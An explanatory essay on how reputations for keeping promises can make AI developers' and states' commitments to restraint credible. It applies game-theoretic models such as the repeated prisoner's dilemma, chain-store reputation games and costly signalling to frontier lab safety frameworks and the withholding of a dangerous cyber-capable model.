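# How a reputation for keeping to principles becomes a credible commitment in AI governance

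## Why is it hard to believe a promise of restraint in AI?

A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe its maker will keep, even when breaking it would benefit the maker. Economists and strategists have studied such promises since the 1950s, usually in wage talks, monetary policy or nuclear deterrence. They matter in AI governance because so much of the promised restraint is voluntary. Companies say they will hold back dangerous models and governments say they will limit what they build or sell, but in most cases no court or treaty body can make them do it. Observers then rely on reputation, which is how they expect an actor to behave based on what it has done before.

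A case from April 2026 shows the difficulty. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had built a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tech Brew's *Mythos continues to mystify* (2026), it could find decades-old flaws in software, combine several into a new attack and write the working attack code by itself. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to more than 40 organisations to find and repair holes in their own code. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI and other firms were already working on models with similar abilities. Anthropic worded its statement with some care. It wrote, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", in a passage reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, and added that it hoped to release models of this class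 widely once it had better safeguards.

Suppose a competitor had released an equally capable model that May, with weaker safeguards. Attackers would have had such a tool anyway, so Anthropic's restraint would have protected fewer people than it did in April. Customers who wanted the capability would have bought it elsewhere. The case for holding back would have shrunk just as its cost rose, and this could have happened even if every word in April was sincere. Anyone watching in April could see that far ahead, and had reason to discount the announcement accordingly. (In the event Anthropic released a safer version, Claude Fable 5, to the public by June, as Urwin (2026), in *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*, recounts.)

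### The commitment problem

Economists call this time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if the action that was best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But people know that once the houses stand, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and army engineers then build the dams. The government reverses its decision even though it has learned nothing new and its goals have not changed.

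Their two-period model locates the trouble exactly. A government sets policies π₁ and π₂, the public responds with decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. The public's early decision x₁ depends on the policy it expects later. A government able to bind itself at the start would choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term captures how the later policy, π₂, affects people's earlier actions, x₁, because they anticipated it. By the second period, x₁ can no longer change, so a government free to choose again drops that term and chooses a different π₂, as the public had foreseen.

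The same reasoning applies to an AI company. Its x₁ is whatever others do because they believe its promise, such as a rival slowing down, a legislature deciding not to write a bill, or an engineer taking a job. Once they have acted, influencing those choices is no longer a reason for the company to keep its promise. Kydland and Prescott stressed that short-sightedness does not cause the problem, since their policymaker considers the entire future at every step. Being thoughtful and well-meaning is therefore not enough for a company's management to avoid it.

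Promises are harder to make believable than threats in one respect, because a promise that works still has to be carried out, while a threat that works makes the other side back down and never has to be. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, observed that an agreement needs promises whenever it leaves either side an incentive to cheat. His example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him, and both would be better off if the oath were binding, but the prisoner has no way to make it so.

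The available work suggests that AI developers have an incentive to cheat on a promise of restraint, but how strong it is remains uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes labs as having commercial reasons to lower their standards when a competitor does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support, finding that a player's position in the race and the opponent's behaviour both mattered to how safely the player developed. That finding came from exploratory analysis of a short race in which the risks fell only on the player who took them. The experiment also left out reputation, which might restrain a real company.

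### What can make a promise believable

Four things can make a promise of restraint believable: the promiser's own interest in keeping it, outside enforcement, physical removal of the option to defect (break the promise for one's own gain), and reputation.

A promise of restraint requires no trust if keeping it is in the promiser's own interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government involvement. In the pattern it studies, the leading firm races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research and institutions can handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The firm behind always races. The leader's pause is believable as long as it is actually ahead and fears a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that in models of this kind, low risk keeps firms racing indefinitely,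 and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

Businesses ordinarily rely on outside enforcement to make their promises believable. Schelling pointed out that the "right" to be sued is one of a corporation's legal privileges because it gives the firm the power to make a promise. Nobody would lend to a firm that could not be sued. AI has only the beginnings of such enforcement. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose transparency requirements, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management was still voluntary, and they thought it was too early to judge what the new laws would change. Governments can also withdraw such rules, as the United States did in January 2025, when an executive order revoked the previous administration's federal safety requirements. When states make promises to each other,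 there is usually no court to enforce them.

Where possible, removing the option to act is the most convincing way to promise restraint. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines an AI equivalent called a foreclosure guarantee, in which a state builds only systems that lack some threatening capability or that refuse to use it even when their operator asks. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and a suspicious foreign government would need to check every system it knew about and satisfy itself that no secret ones existed. Companies face a similar obstacle because a lab that deletes a model still knows how to train another.

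That leaves reputation, which Schelling called "sometimes the only means" of commitment. It works as a kind of collateral. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a small claim more convincingly than a private driver can, because looking soft would weaken its position in the other accidents it has to settle. Any actor that expects future dealings already has a reputation to put at risk, and needs no judge or new technology to do so. But this works only while those dealings are worth more than the gain from cheating now, and only if observers know both what the actor promised and what it then did.

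Advanced AI makes reputation a less reliable guarantee of a promise, for two reasons that Patell and Guest set out for states. They consider an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A country that gained a decisive and lasting advantage might no longer need anyone's good opinion, so the penalty for breaking its word would shrink just when the temptation was greatest. Intentions also change, because officials leave office or may come to want different things. Patell and Guest conclude that breaking the promise would probably still carry some reputational penalty, but that this would probably not be enough alone to make the promise credible. They are more hopeful when the adversary is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, because modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent a war.

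### Cheap talk and costly signals

A reputation has to come from evidence, and announcements are often poor evidence. Cheap talk is communication that has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that it can still be informative, using the example of an applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally also prefers the job that fits her, she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. But if the demanding job pays better, so that a low-ability Sally values it at 2 and the easier job at 1, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

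Promises of restraint are usually hard to believe because the public's trust benefits a lab whether or not it would really hold its model back after a rival's release. Urwin left open whether Anthropic was sincere about Mythos and thought that other companies eager to stay relevant might copy the approach. Farrell and Rabin note, however, that vague statements can carry some information when interests partly overlap, and that people in practice lie less than the theory predicts.

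A costly signal is a statement or action that has a downside for the sender, ideally one that an insincere actor would be unwilling to accept. In a 2023 brief, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied four types of costly signal to AI, following the classification in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
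| Tying hands | Later, and only after breaking the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever happens next | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever happens next | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible cost | At once, with some of it recoverable through later conduct | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

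Expense alone is limited evidence that a promise of restraint is sincere. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive state gains even more from being believed than a restrained one, because being believed gives it time to become dominant. It will therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that a sincere state would. A penalty for breaking the promise does separate the two, such as the loss of a valued reputation staked on a public pledge, or of assets held in escrow. By this standard, Anthropic's withholding of Mythos is moderate evidence. The company gave up sales, which is stronger evidence than words alone, but it gave up less than it first appears if it expects to sell a safer version within months.

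### Who makes the promises

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make most of their promises of restraint in frontier safety frameworks. These are published policies on how a lab tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. The policies center on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The "if" is a model that can give a malicious actor good enough advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot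 meet those conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development as the warning signs appear.

Karnofsky argued that conditional commitments are appealing partly because people who think the danger is imminent and people who think it is remote can both sign them, since the expensive safeguards apply only if the dangerous capability arrives. This condition is also a weakness, because the lab has to apply the safeguards when it has just built its most powerful model and is likely to be most tempted to release it.

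Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, accepted a common promise of restraint at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", and may change its approach if it publicly explains why. The resulting frameworks differ in how much they promise. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, Meta would stop development at its highest risk level, while Microsoft called for further review and mitigations. Anthropic's early policy included a commitment to pause, which the company later dropped. Outsiders have had few ways to check any of this, because public information is scarce and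 standard external audits do not exist.

States promise restraint through treaties and make commitments through export controls, which limit sales of sensitive goods, such as advanced AI chips, to certain countries or buyers. By imposing these controls, a government tells chipmakers, allies and the targeted country that it will keep refusing sales even when they would be lucrative.

### Who holds the reputation

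An actor has a separate reputation with each audience, and each audience sees different things. Rivals use a lab's record to decide whether slowing down would leave them exposed. Governments use it to decide how far to rely on voluntary measures, and foreign governments may not separate a company's conduct from its country's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but some have mixed motives. Google and Microsoft, for example, were among the companies given access to Mythos, and both develop their own AI models. The public can vote or press for laws, but it may not mind every broken promise. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to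 gain from it.

A company's employees are best placed to see whether it is keeping a promise of restraint. Outsiders can tell whether it is selling a model, but they have much more trouble finding out what it has built and kept for its own use. Employees know, and they can resign or talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that people at both companies feared their models were too unsafe to release.

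## When does keeping a promise pay better than breaking it?

A lab that breaks a promise of restraint gains now but loses later, when others stop trusting it. Game theorists study this trade-off with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two frontier labs have promised each other to hold back a dangerous kind of model. Each can keep the promise or race. The table gives one lab's payoff, in arbitrary units, for each combination of choices.

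| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Lab races** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Racing earns a lab 5 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better either way, so labs that play only once both race and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both held back. The temptation to race when the rival holds back, T − R, is 5 − 3 = 2.

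Repetition can reverse this. Let d be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a lab values the next round compared with this one. Suppose both labs follow a permanent-punishment strategy, known as a grim trigger: hold back until the other lab races, then race in every round after that. A lab that keeps its promise earns

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

A lab that breaks it earns T once and P from then on:

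T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Keeping the promise pays at least as well if R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A lab with a discount factor of 0.6 earns 7.5 by keeping its promise and 6.5 by breaking it. The threat of permanent racing is believable because racing is each lab's best response when its rival races. Permanent racing is also the harshest punishment available, since a lab can always get at least P by racing. So below the threshold, no other punishment would keep both labs holding back in every round.

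If T rises to 11 because one lab has built a model worth far more than its earlier ones, the threshold becomes (11 − 3)/(11 − 1), or 0.8. The lab with a discount factor of 0.6 would now earn 12.5 by defecting and still only 7.5 by keeping its word, though its patience and its record haven't changed. The high payoff doesn't have to last, because a defector collects T only once. A lab could therefore keep a promise through years of ordinary releases and still have good reason to break it at the first major breakthrough.

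### A race with a finish line

The calculation so far assumes that the labs will always meet again. If there is a chance q that the game ends after each round, for instance because one side gains a decisive lead, the effective discount factor falls to d(1 − q). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that it makes little mathematical difference whether a player discounts the next round out of impatience or because it may never come.

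With d = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the effective discount factor is 0.45, which is below the 0.5 needed for restraint. Even at the original payoffs, breaking the promise earns about 5.8 and keeping it about 5.5. A lab this patient would hold back as long as q stayed below about 0.44. With T at 11, a chance of only 12 percent per round would be enough to make it defect. These figures probably overstate the lab's incentive to keep its promise, because the calculation assumes that the end is equally likely whatever the lab does. If racing also improves the lab's chance of winning the decisive lead, T is higher still.

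Cooperation fares worse if both labs know that the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future cooperation to protect, so both race. In round nine they know that both will race in round ten whatever happens now, so they gain nothing by holding back and race then too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it implies that perfectly rational players never cooperate in such a game, however patient they are.

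Cooperation can unravel even if the players don't know exactly when the game will end. According to Becker and Cudd, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if both players can work out a stage after which the game is too unlikely to continue for punishment to matter, they will expect defection at that stage, and cooperation unravels backward from there. This is a serious problem for promises about advanced AI. If two labs both believe that the first to reach some capability will win for good, and roughly agree on when, each has reason to doubt the other's word well before then. Executives who tell investors that the race will be settled within a few years give rivals reason to doubt their promises.

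Real people cooperate more than backward induction predicts. In experiments with a long fixed number of rounds, they behave much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that the payoffs and other features of such games significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start, when backward induction predicts no cooperation. But *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) compared games that ended at random with games of fixed length and found that a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunism, closely matching the theory. The breakdown of cooperation in the last few rounds is a concern for AI promises, because the end of the race may matter more than its early years.

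### The danger of racing and the speed of detection

Some researchers doubt that the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence would be so dangerous that a state would rather cooperate with a cooperating rival than defect on it. In the notation above, R would be larger than T, and a state would race only because it feared that its rival would. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

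AI executives may see it this way. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that he would prefer it, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Neither answer committed the speaker to anything, so both are weak evidence.

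Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote this exchange and examine why agreement might be hard even then. In their model, two firms advance a technology, and the further it advances, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Either firm can stop, but it cannot start again. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm can immediately see the other stop, they never race forever. If detection is too slow, a firm that stops keeps falling behind until its rival responds, and in some equilibria neither ever stops and disaster is certain. (In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone.) Slow detection can therefore prevent restraint even when both firms want it.

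Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, models firms that can speed up and slow down at will. It considers a grim trigger, the threat to race permanently after any breach. When both firms can see each other's progress, and the risk is not high enough to make a firm slow down while its rival races, this threat can keep both at a safe pace if and only if each firm values that outcome at least as much as both racing. The condition doesn't include a separate gain from cheating because the rival responds immediately, before the cheater can benefit.

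Firms are again tempted to break the promise when they can hide their development. Suppose capabilities become visible only after a lag L, and the safe pace is a fraction g of full speed. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead afterwards. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms will both keep to the safe pace only if the lag is below some limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to the company, could help by reporting progress before release.

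This result suggests treating a "round" in the simple model as the time it takes others to notice a breach and respond. Take a lab that values a payoff next year at 0.7 of the same payoff this year. If others would respond within a month, the lab's discount factor per round is about 0.97, and it would keep its promise even when T is 11. If they would need a year, the factor is 0.7, and the lab would keep its promise under the original payoffs but not when T is 11. If they would need two years, the factor is 0.49, and the lab would break its promise in both cases.

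A lasting lead makes promises even harder to sustain, because the defector then earns more than P during the punishment. If it earns 2 per round instead of 1, the threshold discount factor in the original game rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it earns 3, it does as well during the punishment as it would have by keeping its word, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to deter it.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out a similar calculation for states. It gives cooperation a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, and assumes that the first defector's chance of winning the resulting race depends on how fast others detect the violation. With rapid detection, that chance might be close to one half. Suppose winning is worth 2 and, for simplicity, losing is worth 0. Defection is then worth at most 2 × 0.5 = 1, and any risk of catastrophe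 makes it worth less than cooperation. If slow detection raises the chance of winning to 0.9, defection is worth more than cooperation unless the risk of catastrophe is above about 44 percent.

### Punishment by third parties

In the two-lab game only the injured rival can punish, and a lab may decide that one rival's cooperation is worth losing. A breach costs more if customers, governments and other labs also respond. Suppose defection brings a single gain of T − R but spoils n relationships, each worth R − P per round. Restraint then requires

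d ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + n(R − P)]

With T at 11, one relationship gives the familiar threshold of 0.8, while five bring it down to 0.44. (This assumes that the lab cannot cheat all five separately at the same moment, in which case its gain would grow along with its loss.)

The other parties can respond to a broken promise only if they find out about it. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed this with a model inspired by medieval merchants, who might never trade with the same partner twice. If every merchant knows how the others have behaved, a cheat's next partner can punish him on the victim's behalf, and merchants who are patient enough stay honest with every partner. If each merchant knows only his own dealings, and his conduct can never affect how a future partner behaves, everyone cheats at every opportunity, however patient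 they are.

Information alone is not quite enough, because checking a partner's record and complaining about a cheat both cost money and mostly benefit other people. In the model, a private judge solves this by keeping a list of unpaid judgments. Merchants pay to consult the list, and only those who have consulted it may bring a complaint. The judge cannot force anyone to pay compensation, but a merchant who refuses loses his future trade. This can keep merchants honest even when cheating is very profitable. In one example, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, consulting the judge uses up a third of the profit, and half of any compensation is lost in transfer, yet merchants with a discount factor of 0.9 remain honest.

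Legal historians dispute the history behind the model. Kadens argues in *The Medieval Law Merchant* that medieval commerce had little room for a specialised merchant law and that merchants had little need of one. The model's mathematics does not depend on that history, but the fairs are poor evidence that such a system ever worked.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) proved that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even when its members know only their own experience. A player who has been cheated starts cheating others, the cheating spreads, and fear of setting this off deters members from cheating in the first place. Milgrom and his co-authors note that a minor disturbance can end honest trade altogether in such a system. Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation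 or a licence, which others update by a fixed rule. Labels seem much better suited to AI, because one lab's breach should not be punished by a race among all labs.

Frontier AI meets some of these conditions better than others. It has few players, which makes cooperation easier, but much of their conduct is hidden. A customer who boycotts a lab over a broken safety promise also gives up a useful product, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. A formal penalty could reduce the need for such boycotts. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can pledge safe conduct, and only those who break a pledge face a sanction, either from the partner they misled or from an outside institution. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, private and collective interests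 conflict if the chance of a disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. In that range, pledges backed by sanctions produced more safe development than punishment without pledges. However, the sanction in the model slows the offender down, which is a much stronger penalty than a bad reputation.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The conditions above describe when restraint can last if both labs already expect it, but they don't create that expectation. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that if two players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided it gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. In the two-lab game, this includes permanent restraint, restraint half the time, and arrangements in which one lab races more often than the other. Permanent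 racing is also an equilibrium, however patient the labs are, because neither gains by holding back while the other races. The folk theorem therefore shows that self-interested rivals can trust each other, but gives no reason to expect that they will.

Experiments support this reading. Dal Bó and Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as players gained experience. Their later survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2016), found that cooperation was more likely where it could be an equilibrium, but not guaranteed. Early choices also seem to matter. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, each round after the fifth had a 20 percent chance of being the last, and players who chose unsafe development in the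 first round were more likely to choose it later.

The payoff S did not affect the condition for restraint, but it matters when a lab is unsure what its rival will do. Suppose the lab thinks there is a probability x that its rival is playing the grim trigger, and otherwise expects it to race whatever happens. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, playing the grim trigger too beats racing only if x is at least 0.5. If the lab would lose its best customers and staff by holding back alone, so that S is −4, x must be at least 0.83. With S back at 0 and a discount factor of 0.9, about 0.06 is enough. A patient lab can therefore try restraint on slight evidence that its rival will do the same, while an impatient lab, or one that would lose a lot by holding back alone, needs to be nearly sure. A record of kept promises might supply that evidence. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated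 Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) describes how even a small chance that a patient player always keeps to its rule eliminates the equilibria in which that player does badly.

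## How does a record of kept promises change what others expect?

A record of kept promises is evidence only if observers are unsure what kind of actor they face. If everyone knew exactly what a lab wanted and how patient it was, they could work out its next move without looking at its past. Game theorists usually assume that the actor is either a commitment type, which keeps to its rule whatever the temptation, or an opportunist, which keeps its word only when that serves its interests. The lab's reputation is the probability observers assign to its being the commitment type, and each promise it keeps or breaks can change that probability.

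### The chain-store game

Economists first worked this out for threats. In their example, a chain store has shops in 100 towns, and in one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 2 in a town if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market and earn nothing, or start a price war and lose 1. The rival gains 0.5 from a shared market and loses 0.5 in a price war. The chain wants a reputation for fighting for the same reason that a lab might want one for restraint. Both give something up now and benefit only if doing so changes what others expect later.

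If everyone knows these payoffs, backward induction rules out such a reputation, just as it rules out cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it won't fight. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore can't deter the last rival, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. Reinhard Selten described this result in 1978, and it became known as the chain-store paradox. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course on game theory, asks what the next rival should do if the first 100 have all entered and the chain has fought every one of them. By backward induction, the next rival should still enter, even though the same reasoning wrongly predicted that the chain would not fight the first 100.

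Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little doubt is enough to change the outcome. In their example, the rivals think there is a 10 percent chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it gains from a price war. Otherwise it is "weak" and has the payoffs above. With 100 towns, the first 97 rivals stay out because they expect even a weak chain to fight, since sharing the market once would reveal its weakness and invite everyone else in. However many towns there are, only the last three rivals have any reason to enter.

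A price war in an early town would leave the rivals' estimate that the chain is strong at 10 percent, because a weak chain would have fought too. In the 98th town, a weak chain has less future business to protect and fights only one time in three. The rival there expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4, and enters. If the chain fights, the estimate rises to 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. If it shares the market, the estimate drops to zero.

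Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached much the same result by assuming a different kind of doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that the chain may simply be following a rule, and so will respond next time as it did last time. They point out that without some suspicion of this kind, past behaviour would not help rivals predict what the chain will do. They also found that the more often a firm expects to use a reputation, the more the reputation is worth and the more the firm will pay to build it.

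These results depend on which kinds of actor observers consider possible. Wolitzky notes that a small chance of a chain store that always shares the market would change nothing. Similarly, a lab can't earn a reputation for restraint from people who are certain that no company would ever give up a decisive advantage, because no record can raise a probability that starts at zero.

### How many times can a kept promise surprise people?

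*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) extended the argument from the chain store to a wide class of games in which one long-lived player faces a series of short-lived ones. The proof relies on counting how many times observers can be surprised.

Let m be the probability that observers put on the commitment type at the start. Let pₜ be the probability they give to the promised act just before round t, allowing for both types. A commitment type performs the act for certain, so if it happens, Bayes' rule gives

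belief after round t = (belief before round t)/pₜ

If observers gave the act a 50 percent chance, seeing it doubles their belief in the commitment type. If they were already sure of it, their belief stays where it was. After T rounds in which the actor has always kept its promise,

belief = m/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

Now suppose that in k of those rounds observers gave the promised act a probability below n. Each of these rounds multiplies their belief by more than 1/n, and the other rounds can't lower it. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, m/nᵏ cannot exceed 1 either. Taking logarithms gives the bound, which Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, proves in this form:

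k ≤ ln(m)/ln(n)

With m = 0.01 and n = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 6.6, so observers can think the promise more likely to fail than to hold in at most six of the rounds in which the actor keeps it. Six such surprises raise a belief of 1 percent to at least 64 percent, and a seventh would raise it above 100 percent, which is impossible. Observers who start out ten times as sceptical, with m = 0.001, can be surprised like this at most nine times. High confidence takes longer, since observers who start at 1 percent may put the chance of a kept promise below 90 percent in as many as 43 rounds. The surprises may also come late, because observers might trust the actor for years and then doubt it when circumstances change.

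An opportunist can use this bound by imitating the commitment type. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) illustrate this in *Reputations in Repeated Games* with a firm whose customers each buy once. Each customer chooses between a standard product and a customised one, which is worth buying only if the firm puts in high effort. The table gives the firm's payoffs.

| | Customer buys customised | Customer buys standard |
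|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | 2 | 0 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3 | 1 |

Low effort always earns the firm 1 more, and customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is at least as likely as not. A firm that everybody knows to be an opportunist can therefore end up making low effort forever and earning 1 a round. But suppose customers think there is a 1 percent chance that it always makes high effort. If the firm does exactly that, it earns 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. Putting the bad rounds first, which is the worst case, its average payoff per round with discount factor d is at least

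0 × (1 − d⁶) + 2 × d⁶ = 2d⁶

By imitation, the firm can always guarantee itself a payoff of about 1.88 if d is 0.99 and 1.47 if d is 0.95. It must therefore earn at least that much in any equilibrium, which rules out equilibria in which nobody ever trusts a patient firm. An impatient firm gains nothing from the guarantee. At d = 0.8 the guaranteed payoff is 0.52, less than the firm would earn from low effort forever, and it exceeds 1 only when d is above about 0.89.

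The floor applies to the firm's earnings and only loosely constrains its conduct. Under Li and Pei's formula, a very patient firm in this example might make high effort in as little as a third of rounds. In two thirds of rounds, customers buy the customised product and the firm makes high effort half the time, earning 2.5 on average. In the remaining third, it makes low effort, customers buy the standard product, and it earns 1. Its overall average is 2, the same as a perfectly reliable firm would earn. High trust and high revenue are therefore weak evidence that a company is keeping its promises.

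### When the audience is a rival

The customers in these models each buy once and care only about what the firm does that day. Rival labs and governments plan ahead, so a good record is much less persuasive to them. Suppose one lab holds back round after round while its rival races. The rival becomes convinced that the lab will keep holding back for as long as the rival races. But the rival needs to know whether the lab would still hold back once the rival had slowed down too, and the record contains no evidence about that. The rival may suspect that the lab is waiting for that moment to sprint ahead.

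The problem can arise even when the players want the same thing. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps and Thomas in which two equally patient players each earn 1 if both choose a certain action and nothing otherwise. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to that action, but in some equilibria both still earn almost nothing. A more patient player is willing to lead by example more times, but an equally patient partner can also hold out for more convincing. The guarantee can return if one player is much more patient than the other and monitoring is noisy, because noise sometimes produces the untested situations by accident, but those conditions don't describe two leading labs very well. The six-round calculation is therefore much better support for a lab's reputation with its customers than with its competitors.

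### Easy promises and hard ones

So far every kept promise has involved the same temptation. In practice a lab may keep dozens of promises that cost it almost nothing, such as publishing a routine test report, before it faces one that costs it a great deal. Suppose observers put the chance that a lab is a commitment type at 10 percent. Suppose also that an opportunist would keep its word 90 percent of the time when temptation is low and 20 percent when it is high. (These figures are only for illustration.) After ten kept promises under low temptation, the observers' belief is

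0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.24

After a single kept promise under high temptation, with no other record, it is

0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

| Record | Belief that the lab is a commitment type |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Ten easy promises kept | 24% |
| One hard promise kept | 36% |
| Ten easy promises and one hard one kept | 61% |
| Two hard promises kept | 74% |

The calculation is simpler in odds, which here start at 1 to 9. If an opportunist would have done the same thing with probability q, seeing the act multiplies the odds on the commitment type by 1/q, so an act is informative only to the extent that an opportunist would have been unlikely to do it. Keeping an easy promise multiplies the odds by 1.11 and keeping a hard one multiplies them by 5, so it takes more than fifteen easy promises kept to match one hard one.

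In this arithmetic, the weight of a long record of easy promises depends on how often an opportunist would keep them, which observers rarely know well. If an opportunist keeps easy promises 90 percent of the time, a hundred kept in a row would make observers almost certain that they face a commitment type. If the figure is 99 percent, the same record would raise their belief only to 23 percent, and at 100 percent it would not change their belief at all. Nobody can estimate what a lab without principles would do precisely enough to tell these cases apart, so it seems unwise to put much weight on the length of such a record.

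For the same reason, the expense of keeping a promise is limited evidence on its own. Like the weak chain in an early price war, a lab might turn down a lucrative contract because it expects the trust of regulators and recruits to earn it more later. Observers have to ask what the lab would have gained overall by breaking its promise, after subtracting what it would have lost later. The strength of the evidence from labs' actual refusals depends on the same question.

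Observers also need to see how strong the temptation was. If they think a promise was equally likely to be easy or hard to keep, they will expect an opportunist to keep it 55 percent of the time. One kept promise then raises their belief that the lab is principled from 10 percent to only 17 percent, even if the promise was hard to keep. A lab that has given something up therefore gains by letting outsiders check what it gave up, for instance by showing them the offer it refused. Its own account of the sacrifice isn't enough, because an opportunist would exaggerate too.

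### Why reputations fade

In the calculations above, observers always know whether the lab kept its promise, and a single breach permanently exposes an opportunist. In practice, an outside inspector may miss a breach or raise an alarm about a lab that did nothing wrong. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under such conditions no opportunist can keep up a reputation forever for doing something it would rather not do.

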